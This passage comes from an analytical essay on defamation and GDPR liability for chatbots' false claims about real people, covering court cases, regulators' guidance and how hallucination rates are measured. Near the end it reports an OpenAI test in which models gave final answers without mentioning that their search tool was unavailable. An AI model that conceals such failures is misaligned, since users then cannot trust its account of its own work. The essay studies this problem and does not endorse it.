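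Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and so had to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. Walters said his radio programme attracts 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment. He objected that nobody had been debating embezzlement at SAF before ChatGPT generated the false claim, and that a defendant should not be able to create the controversy that makes its victim a public figure. OpenAI defined the controversy more broadly, as the advocacy of gun-rights organisations. If other courts accept such broad definitions, a campaigner known for a single cause could have to prove actual malice even over an invented crime.

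Both sides used the warnings to argue about actual malice. OpenAI presented them as proof that it had taken care. Walters replied that a company that constantly tells users its output may be false must know it is circulating falsehoods. He compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins a story by saying it may not be true. He also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody else on Earth did.

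Cason sided with OpenAI. According to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, she wanted evidence that somebody at the company had reason to think "the specific challenged output itself" was probably false. Her distinction between suspecting a specific output and knowing in general that errors occur is sensible, because newspaper editors also know that some of their articles contain mistakes without knowing which ones.

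But nobody at a chatbot company reads an answer before the user does, so nobody there can know that it is false. Under the actual malice standard, a public figure could therefore hardly ever win a case over the first appearance of a false claim, however serious. In a footnote, OpenAI called it "highly unlikely" that Walters could ever prove actual malice over computer output. Walters complained that on this reasoning a company could release such a machine "with impunity because no person is involved".

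A complaint to the provider could change this, because the company's employees would then know about the false claim. Walters did not complain before he sued. Robby Starbuck says he repeatedly warned Google, and Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, treated those warnings as one reason Walters's defeat did not settle Starbuck's case.

### Whether Walters had lost anything

Walters conceded in his deposition that the output had not harmed him, and OpenAI quoted messages in which he celebrated the "massive publicity" the case had brought him. He asked for presumed damages, which a court can award without proof of loss when a statement accuses someone of a crime. Cason held that his concession had rebutted the presumption of harm.

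Walters could not get punitive damages either, because Georgia requires claimants to ask for a correction first. He argued that asking would have been useless, since Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not retract in a later session what ChatGPT had written in an earlier one.

Most of this would not help a provider against someone who could show a real loss, as Wolf River Electric says it can. But Goldman notes that the ruling gives another reason that applies beyond Walters, which is that presumed and punitive damages both require actual malice when a statement involves a matter of public concern. OpenAI's brief cites Georgia precedent that applies this rule even to private individuals.

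That could leave some people with a real injury and no compensation. An applicant whom a landlord rejects without explanation cannot prove why she lost the flat. If a court considered the false claim a matter of public concern, it could presume damage only if she proved actual malice. Walters, a national radio host, argued that a falsehood shown to a single subscriber was not a matter of public concern. That argument seems stronger for an unknown tenant than for him.

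English law might produce a similar result for different reasons. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that claimants in England and Wales must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult when the only person who saw the statement did not believe it. It is also hard to tell how many people have seen a false claim, because a chatbot's answers vary from user to user. English courts have not yet settled who counts as the publisher of an AI-generated statement.

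### Whether warnings make readers sceptical

To excuse a provider, a warning should change what readers believe. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar and colleagues tested how a warning affected people's reactions to genuine and hallucinated text. The warning made people consider hallucinated text less accurate and dislike it more, but it did not worsen their judgement of genuine text. This supports the defence, since a warning that made people distrust everything equally would be of little use.

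The experiment's other findings are less helpful to providers. A reader who finds an accusation somewhat less credible may still believe it, and Nahar and colleagues conclude that people have limited ability to detect fabricated text. They also suggest that warnings might not stop people from sharing text they consider less accurate, because people share things for other reasons too. Sharing a false claim may harm its subject more than privately believing it, even if the person sharing it has doubts.

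Warnings may also work less well as models improve. Tedone expects that as people come to trust AI more, they will be more likely to accept its output without checking, despite disclaimers. Even in 2023, when ChatGPT was new, repeated warnings did not stop Riehl from suspecting, for a while, that a friend had embezzled money.

The defence also assumes that readers with doubts will check. Pew Research Center (2025) analysed browsing data shared by 900 US adults. It found that 58% of them made at least one Google search in March 2025 that produced an AI summary, and that Google users were less likely to click on result links when a summary appeared.

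If fewer people open any linked page, fewer will notice that the sources do not support an accusation. Clicking on a link is only one way to check a claim, though, and a person who reads something alarming about a prospective business partner may be more careful than someone looking up a recipe. The Munich court ruled that readers' ability to check the links did not excuse Google.

Neither study measured how people react to a false accusation against a named person. Wolf River's allegations suggest that such accusations can be hard to dispel. If the chief executive's assurances could not save one of its contracts, a general notice that AI can make mistakes probably would not have saved it either.

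### Selling answers that nobody should believe

Opponents of this defence usually reply that a provider cannot offer a product as a source of information and then argue in court that no sensible person would believe it. Walters, for example, argued that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool and that people expect a research tool to give them facts. He also relied on *Smith v. Stewart*, a Georgia case in which the label "fiction" did not protect a novel if readers could reasonably take passages as facts about a real person.

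Walters also distinguished a general warning from doubt about a particular statement. OpenAI had cited cases in which cautious language prevented a statement from being defamatory. In one, the speaker used phrases such as "we believe" and "we do not know". Walters argued that those cases involved opinions or predictions, whereas ChatGPT presented the embezzlement story as fact, with only a generic warning. A chatbot that wrote "I have no source for this" beside an accusation would give readers much more useful information than a permanent warning below the text box.

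A generic warning that a chatbot can make mistakes is weak because readers may still have good reason to believe its accusations. If nine out of ten criminal accusations it makes are true, a rational reader who knows this rate and nothing else would consider any particular accusation 90% likely to be true, despite the warning. A landlord with several applicants might reject one over an accusation that was much less likely to be true. If the chatbot improved until 99 out of 100 accusations were true, false ones would be rarer, but readers would have more reason to believe them.

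A product can be useful and still make mistakes, as weather forecasts do, so a provider can honestly tell users that its product is usually right and that they should check anything important. The provider contradicts itself only if it also argues that, because of its warnings, no reasonable reader would take any answer as fact. OpenAI came close to this when it wrote that, given its warnings, "no reasonable person" could take the output about Walters as fact, though it also relied on Riehl's own knowledge.

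The defence is easier to accept if it claims only that a court could treat a warning as evidence that the provider took some care, and as part of what a particular reader knew. The court would need to know what the warning said, where it appeared and who saw it. Adams did not yet know this in Starbuck's case.

AEI defends the Georgia ruling on policy grounds, arguing that it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check AI output against better sources. But the ruling can encourage companies to reduce errors only if courts examine how careful those companies were. If a warning alone were enough to excuse a company, making its model more accurate would not help it further in court.

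Journalists have an incentive to check a chatbot's claims, since a newspaper that printed the embezzlement story without checking it could face a lawsuit. But most people who ask a chatbot about someone will not publish the answer. A customer who cancels a contract because of a false claim, without repeating it, has not defamed anyone, so if the provider is excused too, the company that lost the contract has nobody to sue.

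## The view that a false claim is inaccurate personal data

European data protection law can help someone who cannot show that a reader believed a false claim about them or that the claim caused any loss. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers information about any identifiable living person. It requires the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use that information, to keep it accurate. On this view, a chatbot's false sentence about someone is inaccurate personal data, like a wrong address in a bank's files, and the person can demand that the company correct it.

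Damage to reputation is irrelevant, so a wrong birth date is enough. But the GDPR doesn't protect companies, so it also misses some claims that defamation law or similar rules would catch:

| Statement | Could the subject sue over reputation? | On this view, is it inaccurate personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives the wrong birth date for a public figure | No, because the mistake is harmless | Yes |
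| A chatbot tells a man that he murdered his own children | Probably only if somebody else saw it too | Yes |
| An AI Overview connects a publishing house with a scam | Yes, as in Munich | No, because the subject is a company |
| A chatbot reports that Elin Marsh, the fictional vet, failed an exam, which is true | No | No |

Three of the law's articles matter most. The first, Article 5(1)(d), sets out the accuracy principle, which requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The controller must also take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct without delay any data that is inaccurate for the purposes it serves, even if nobody has complained. UK law has kept the same wording, which the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes in its *Generative AI third call for evidence*.

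Article 16 gives the person described a right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay, and incomplete data completed. The right to completion could help someone like Sergii Grybniak if an answer mentioned the fraud allegations against him but omitted that he settled without admitting them. Article 17 gives a right to erasure on certain grounds, such as that the controller no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. Inaccuracy is not one of these grounds, so a person who wants a false claim erased would normally argue that the inaccuracy makes the processing unlawful. Article 17 also has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression.

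### A birth date and a murder conviction

The two best-known complaints about false output come from noyb, an Austrian campaign group that the lawyer Max Schrems founded. It filed the first in April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) identifies this person as Schrems himself. He had asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date of birth for him, and the company replied that this was impossible. According to the complaint, OpenAI also did not disclose what data had led to the wrong date or where that data came from.

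In *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*, noyb argues that a company can at least keep records of its training data to have some idea of its sources. That is reasonable when a model has copied an error. But Kalai and colleagues expect models to guess facts like birthdays, and a guessed date has no source for OpenAI to disclose.

The Austrian authority first tried conciliation. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the authority warned in May 2024 that if conciliation failed, it would send the complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. OpenAI answered Schrems's request for his data in June, but noyb thought the answer was incomplete. In September the authority concluded that the case was not Austria's alone to handle, and by January 2025 a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission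 (DPC) had it. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending in October 2026, two years and five months after filing.

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). The story was false, but Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports that it gave the correct number and sex of his children and named his home town. A neighbour who read it would have had good reason to think it was about him.

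Holmen read the answer himself, so he would have had to find another reader to sue for defamation, but his GDPR complaint did not require one. noyb (2025) filed the complaint on March 20, 2025 with the data protection authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU. Relying on the accuracy principle, noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model to stop producing inaccurate results. According to noyb, the DPC had become the lead authority by June 30, 2025. The case was still pending in November 2026.

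### How Italy's fine fell away

Both complaints moved to Ireland because of the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule. When a company has its main European establishment in one country, that country's data protection authority leads cases that affect people in several countries. Italy's fine on OpenAI was overturned because of the same rule.

Italy's authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing the data of people in Italy in March 2023, after press reports of a data breach. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions, including a mechanism for rectification and erasure (Chiara, 2025). In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign.

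The judgment on that fine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) lists five charges against OpenAI: failing to report the data breach to the Garante, to identify a legal basis before training its models, to inform people properly, to check users' ages, and to run an earlier information campaign. None of them concerns accuracy, so even if the fine had been upheld, it would not have settled whether an invented murder breaches Article 5(1)(d).

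Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante notified OpenAI of the charges and nearly nine months before it imposed the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, and that it had sent the files on continuing breaches to Ireland. Colla rejected this distinction. Relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, she held that a pending case must move if the company gains a main establishment before the final decision. She did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds.

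*Establish, Then Escape?* finds this reasoning unpersuasive and says it opens an enforcement gap. A company could launch a product across Europe with no establishment there, then open an office during an investigation and so remove the case from the authority that began it. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls the annulment a procedural defeat with the practical effect of a defeat on the merits. Whether it has that effect depends on Ireland, which can still investigate. But Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports no other final decision by a European authority on ChatGPT's first months.

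For now, the view rests mostly on regulators' guidance. Regulators agree on more than their critics might expect, but they differ on what a model contains and how much a warning can achieve.

### Whether a model contains data about anyone

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, makes the most developed argument for limiting the GDPR's reach. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data, so nobody can demand that the model itself be corrected.

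The argument starts with how models handle text, which software first cuts into fragments called tokens. The German for "Mia Müller has lied" becomes tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "gel" and "ogen". Training then adjusts billions of numbers that capture how likely tokens are to follow one another in a given context. For example, "ller" often follows "Mü", and "gel" can begin "gelogen" (lied) or "gelb" (yellow). According to the HmbBfDI, these numbers reflect patterns in language and contain no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

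The EU's Court of Justice has treated vehicle identification numbers and exam answers as personal data. The HmbBfDI argues that each of these points to a particular person, whereas a fragment like "ller" points to nobody. Researchers have made some models reproduce personal details from their training text, but the HmbBfDI replies that this usually takes a targeted attack, and that the law counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't require disproportionate effort. A correct detail in an answer might also be a coincidence.

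The account of tokens is accurate, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A digital photograph is also a set of numbers, and it can depict a face even though no single number does. The small models that Ferrando and colleagues tested also gave correct facts about some basketball players without any attack. Coincidence could explain one correct birthday, but not correct facts about large numbers of people. OpenAI itself writes in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that models may learn from personal information "to recognize public figures and well-known entities".

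Other authorities have since set a test for anonymity that many models would probably fail. *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, summarises an EDPB opinion of December 2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person concerned, both the risk of somebody extracting their data directly from the model and the risk of a query producing it, intentionally or not, are insignificant. It is hard to see how a model that reliably gives a serving politician's birthday could pass.

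The HmbBfDI may no longer hold its original view. Pesch (2025) reports, citing two independent sources, that the authority expressly abandoned it at a Cologne court hearing about Meta's AI training, but this account is second-hand. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) takes the middle position that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who has access to the output. The same model might then contain personal data for a company that asks it about people but not for one that uses it to sort invoices.

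The dispute over whether a model contains personal data matters less for invented claims than it seems to. The HmbBfDI accepts that people can demand access, erasure or rectification for a system's input and output, even if not for the model inside it. Holmen's supposed murders presumably never appeared in the training text, so there was no stored record of them to correct, and his complaint concerns what ChatGPT displayed. The dispute does affect what an authority could order. If the model contains personal data, an authority could require changes to it, and the EDPS accepts that a controller may sometimes have to retrain a model. Otherwise, the authority could act only on the system's input and output.

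The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would treat information as personal data only for an organisation that has means reasonably likely to identify the person. It would also confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop and operate AI. The Commission's text did not change the accuracy principle or the rights to rectification and erasure. The narrower definition might help a developer argue that the contents of a model are not personal data, but it would hardly support that argument about an answer that prints Holmen's full name.

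### Whether a guess can be inaccurate

A provider might argue that a model's answer is only a probable sequence of words, not a record that can be right or wrong. Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn't Store Your Data?* suggests, more mildly, that noyb's 2024 complaint takes the GDPR "a bit too far".

The ICO distinguishes statistical accuracy, which is how often a system's output is correct, from accuracy in data protection law, which is whether information about a person is correct and up to date. It says the law does not require a generative model to be right every time. But a high success rate doesn't make a false statement about Holmen true, just as a bank with excellent records must still correct a wrong address.

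Some statistical outputs escape the objection because they are presented as estimates. If a lender's software puts a customer's risk of default at 12%, the customer's repaying in full does not prove the figure wrong. ChatGPT, however, stated as fact that Holmen had a conviction and described the sentence he received, and he can show that this is false.

The EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT took a similar view. The board set up the taskforce in 2023 to coordinate national investigations and published its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) the following May. The taskforce noted that "due to the probabilistic nature of the system" the model may produce biased or made-up output, a passage quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The taskforce treated this as the cause of the accuracy problem, not as a reason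 to exempt ChatGPT. Its views were preliminary and are not binding.

The EDPS is more explicit in its guidance, which asks EU institutions to control the accuracy of output, including inferences that a model makes about people, and to reconsider using a system if they cannot maintain accuracy. The EDPS acknowledges that a model can hallucinate even with excellent training data. In one of its examples, a recruiter's staff check every AI summary of a job application against the documents the candidate supplied. Such checks are practical for an office with a few hundred applicants, but not for a public chatbot. The guidance also covers only EU institutions, so it does not apply to OpenAI.

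Another possible objection, which OpenAI raised with Canadian regulators, is that Canada's privacy laws do not apply to output that people create for personal purposes. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) rejects this argument because the exemptions for personal use protect individuals, not organisations engaged in commercial activity. The GDPR has a similar exemption for purely personal or household activity by individuals, so the objection would probably fail in Europe for the same reason.

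The harder problem is correcting the claim in practice. The EDPS describes a fictional institution whose personnel chatbot gives false information about an employee's work history. The employee asks for a correction. The institution searches the training data, finds no source for the error and replies that it cannot correct the error because it cannot trace it. The institution accepts the request and instructs the system not to repeat the claim only after the employee sends a full transcript of the chat, including the prompts.

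An employee who has used the chatbot can supply a transcript, but Marsh could not if the chat was a stranger's. The GDPR gives her the right to ask a company what data it has about her, but the company may have no file under her name that would contain the chatbot's answer.

### Whether the purpose lowers the standard

Article 5(1)(d) ties accuracy to the purposes for which a controller processes data, which gives providers a better argument than the one about statistics. Historical records can lawfully be out of date, and the ICO accepts that some generative systems don't need to be accurate either. For example, a tool for game designers may suggest storylines in which real people do invented things, but a tool that summarises customers' complaints must be accurate about the customers. The more people rely on a model for information, or use it to make decisions about others, the more its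 design and testing should focus on accuracy.

According to the ICO's *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, most respondents to its consultation accepted the general link between purpose and accuracy but disagreed about its limits. People in the creative industries doubted that a creative purpose should excuse false portrayals of them. A law firm argued that nobody presents creative content as fact. The ICO left its position largely unchanged.

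A general chatbot is hard to place on either side, because the same product writes novels and answers questions about real people. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a law firm's summary, reports that the taskforce accepted that the purpose of the processing was to train the model and not to provide accurate information. Judged by that purpose alone, ChatGPT's answers would not need to be accurate. But the taskforce also worried that users would take made-up answers for facts. The EDPS points out that developing a system and running it are separate activities with separate purposes, and Holmen typed his question after OpenAI had finished training the model.

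It would also be odd to let a provider choose its own accuracy standard by describing its product as a source of inspiration. The ICO guards against this by looking at how people use a system, and it expects developers to research whether users understand and follow their guidance. If many users treat a chatbot as a reference work, calling it a creative tool does little to lower the standard it must meet.

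The user's request may be a better guide than the product's description to whether an output should be accurate. Someone who asks for a comic story about the prime minister wants something made up, whereas "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" can only be a request for facts. A standard based on the request would exempt fiction and still cover most of the false claims that have led to complaints. None of the regulators has adopted this standard in those terms, and some prompts would be hard to classify, but it fits the ICO's examples well.

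The ICO's reasoning is also weak on invented claims that have no faulty source. The ICO considers a breach likely when inaccurate training data contributes to inaccurate output that has consequences for individuals, which does not describe these claims. It does say that accurate training data will not stop hallucinations, and it treats reputational damage from them as a harm. But it explains the developer's duties mostly in terms of training data and communication, so it is less clear what the developer owes to someone like Holmen.

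### Whether a warning can replace a correction

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and those warnings helped it defeat Mark Walters's lawsuit in Georgia. The EU taskforce considered such measures useful for preventing misunderstanding, but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). It still wanted providers to state explicitly that the text, "although syntactically correct, may be biased or made up", according to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

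The structure of the law supports the taskforce's view. Transparency and accuracy are separate duties in Article 5, so fulfilling one does not fulfil the other. Article 5(1)(d) also names erasure and rectification as the remedies for inaccurate data, and a "this may be wrong" label is neither. noyb, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, argues that a company "can't just spread false information" and then add a small disclaimer. According to the same page, confirmed breaches can bring penalties of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

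The ICO seems more willing to count communication towards compliance. It says that a developer that cannot foresee how others will use its model should explain the model's limits clearly "to meet the developer's data protection accuracy obligations". It also suggests labels and confidence scores. One law firm told the ICO that if disclaimers alone were enough, developers might put less effort into making their models accurate. The ICO did not answer that concern directly and acknowledged that it had received little evidence on whether any of the technical measures work.

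The GDPR requires every reasonable step, so a provider's best reply is that when it cannot prevent a particular error, a prominent warning is all anyone could reasonably ask. But a warning is rarely the only step available. A system can also decline to answer questions about a private person's criminal record, and it seems reasonable to expect this when an answer risks falsely calling someone a murderer. The provider's reply is stronger for a birth date, where the harm is slight and users would lose more from frequent refusals.

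The taskforce noted that OpenAI suggests erasure to people when ChatGPT's complexity makes correction unfeasible. Erasure would give Holmen most of what he wants, because there is no true version of the murder story to replace it with. A public figure like Schrems might prefer that ChatGPT give his real birthday. The GDPR lets the person choose between correction and erasure, so a company that offers Schrems only erasure has not given him the correction he is entitled to under Article 16.

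## Whether the rate of false claims about people can be measured

When Mark Walters sued OpenAI, the company's expert testified that it led the industry in reducing errors. European data protection law requires companies to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. It would be much easier to judge whether a company leads in reducing errors, or has taken every reasonable step, if anyone knew how often its chatbot makes false claims about people and whether that rate is falling.

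Calculating a rate of false claims requires knowing how many a system made and how many chances it had to make one. Published tests count wrong answers to short questions, unsupported statements in biographies, faulty answers about the news, and harmful replies to malicious requests. None of them measures how often ordinary users see a false accusation against a real person.

### Short questions with one right answer

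SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, contains 4,326 factual questions, each written to have one short, undisputed answer. A language model compares each response with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The question writers looked for questions that existing models got wrong, which partly explains high error rates.

OpenAI also built PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people. In April 2025 the company reported hallucination rates of 16% for its o1 model, 33% for the newer o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. The o3 model also gave more correct answers than o1 (59% against 47%). OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. It has since replaced all three models, so these rates do not show how its current products perform.

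Questions like these work well for birth dates and employers but badly for accusations. A test writer can ask which university a politician attended, but "What was she convicted of?" has no right answer if she has no convictions, so a test would not normally include it. Researchers can include such questions if they count a denial as correct. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that the model rejected false premises 80% of the time, up from 76% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. That test was not specifically about people, but a version with invented convictions of real politicians would be fairly easy to build and would test more directly for harmful claims than a question about universities does.

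### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions about people, and each gets 60 right. Model A declines to answer 30 of the remaining 40 and gets 10 wrong. Model B never declines, so it gets 40 wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Declined | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 40% |
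| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 14% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 100% |

The two models are equally accurate, but B makes four times as many false statements. OpenAI reported a similar result for real models in its summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, while the later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, so anyone comparing accuracy alone would have slightly preferred o4-mini.

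"Hallucination rate" can mean any of the last three measures in the table, so published figures are easy to misread. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the last measure in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on this test but only 15th for avoiding hallucination. Both rankings can be right, because a model that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other five would have the worst possible hallucination rate by this measure.

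Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the public part of the same test, which covers 41 topics. The model had to answer from memory, without web search. Anthropic subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones and counts an abstention as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, though the difference was within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

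A single net score hides that change. Out of 100 questions, 57 right answers and no wrong ones would give a score of 0.57, but so would 78 right and 21 wrong. The scoring also rewards a model for answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may be sensible for trivia, but a model that accused people of crimes whenever it was 51% sure would wrongly accuse many of them. To protect the people described, a test would have to penalise a wrong accusation far more than it rewarded a right one, as Kalai and colleagues propose doing with their confidence targets.

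### What developers reported in 2026

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) has the fullest recent account of factual errors in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested three sets of prompts: prompts typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, prompts from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An AI grader with web access checked the responses for errors. OpenAI reported both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim.

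On all three sets, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of the model it replaced. For the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the reduction was over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% on the other sets. These results are good evidence that the models improved. But OpenAI chose prompts on which models were especially likely to fail, and it warns that the results do not show how common errors are in normal use.

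The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) again reported substantially fewer errors, this time only on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the error the user had reported.

However, flagged conversations are a poor place to find false claims about people, because the person described rarely sees the answer and a reader who believes it has no reason to flag it. Tests built from these conversations are therefore more likely to miss convincing accusations than implausible ones.

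The hallucination sections of these two OpenAI cards give no separate result for facts about people and do not mention PersonQA. Anthropic's results on factual hallucination also cover general knowledge, as does SimpleQA Verified, a shorter, corrected version of SimpleQA by Google researchers. Google reported 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 70.2%. Companies may well run tests about people that they do not publish, but outsiders cannot tell from these figures whether the models have become safer for the people they describe.

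One test in the Astra card does resemble the case of Fred Riehl, who gave ChatGPT a link that it could not open and received a story about embezzlement. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and measured how often the final answer did not mention that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra when both used their maximum reasoning effort.

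### Forecasting errors from real conversations

Of OpenAI's publications, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) comes closest to giving a rate for ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, removed the last answer from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Other software then labelled the replacements for various kinds of bad behaviour. The sample was approximately representative, so the results can be expressed as a rate.

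OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. When it checked the method on its previous model, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for prohibited content and about 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, a group of categories that includes fabricated facts.

The company describes the rate of fabricated facts as very low, but adds that the AI judge for this category has lower precision, so more of what it flags is not a violation. Low precision is a serious problem when violations are rare. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 answers contain a false accusation, and a judge catches all 10 but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other answers. It would flag about 110 answers, of which only 10 would contain a false accusation. Human reviewers could check all 110, but only if they could find out whether each accusation was true.

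Even so, this method seems the most promising for providers, who already have the conversations and the software. They could add a category for damaging factual claims about named people, have staff check what the judge flags, and publish the result with the number of cases they could not settle. Outsiders can't do this because they have no access to the conversations.

### Checking whole answers

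FActScore, published in 2023, was an early attempt to grade the several-paragraph answers that chatbots give when asked who somebody is. It breaks a generated biography into short statements of one fact each and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. At the time, human checkers found support for 58% of ChatGPT's statements and 71% of those by Perplexity, an AI service that searches the web. Scores were much lower for obscure people than for famous ones.

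Everyone in the test had a Wikipedia page, however, so even the obscure people were better documented than most of the population. A statement can also be true without being on Wikipedia. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* showed that when a biography mixes up two people with the same name, each statement may have good support even though the biography as a whole is false.

The measured error rate also depends on whether researchers count claims or answers. If 1% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 18% of biographies with 20 claims each will contain at least one error, yet the provider could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

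Neither way of counting measures how serious an error is. A biography with 49 true statements and one false one would score 98% whether the false statement was an invented murder or a wrong graduation year. ChatGPT's answer about Arve Hjalmar Holmen would even have scored higher because it included correct details about his family and home town. Researchers could report accusations separately from other errors or give them more weight, but statistics cannot determine how much more an invented murder should count than a wrong birthday.

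In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published the largest review of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

The study's great strength is that skilled people checked products the public uses, including their web search. The 45% figure covers missing or misleading attribution as well as false answers, though it is often misread as the share of answers that were false. The questions concerned the news, so the people in the answers were mostly prominent, and private individuals would seldom appear in such a sample. Some answers still named Francis as pope weeks after he had died, which is a false claim about a person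 but does little damage.

### Thirty-three biographies of one professor

A person who is not famous can still reliably check claims about himself. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm, gave a range of models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" between April 2025 and February 2026 and checked every answer himself. Of the 33 models in his full ranking, 13 made no errors, the median model made two, and the worst, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, made at least ten.

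The models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981 and credited him with a research post at McGill University and prizes he had never won. Grok 4 added an interest in photography. None of the errors he lists is an accusation, and several are flattering. That may be because text about professors often mentions prizes and posts, which a model can easily recombine. It would be risky to assume that errors about somebody whose name appears mostly in crime reports would also be free of accusations.

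The ranking also depends on how much each model wrote. The longest answer, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long as the shortest, from gpt-5-nano, which made no errors. Counting errors per answer therefore favours models that write little, while counting errors per claim would favour models that include many trivial facts alongside one bad error.

The test used a single prompt and took one answer per model, so it can show that a model makes errors but can't rule them out. Monperrus also used the versions that developers offer to programmers instead of the consumer websites, and where he could, he set the models to choose their most probable words, so the public might have seen different answers. He has no known namesakes, which rules out the kind of confusion that Jeffery Battle complained of. He isn't widely known, but he has published far more about his work than most people have.

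He checked 33 biographies by hand, but that wouldn't be practical for thousands, so he also tried AI judges. He gave five models a list of the errors he had found and asked which errors appeared in each biography. He scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a judge's reports that are right with the share of the errors it finds. The scores ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o mini to 0.93 for Gemini 3 Pro, which had made four errors in its biography of him.

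Even the best judge missed one known error in eight. More importantly, the judges only compared text against a list of known errors, so they could not detect new ones, as Monperrus notes. A grader with web access, like OpenAI's, can do better where the facts are public, but it cannot check details that no website records, such as whether Monperrus likes photography.

### A thousand requests for defamation

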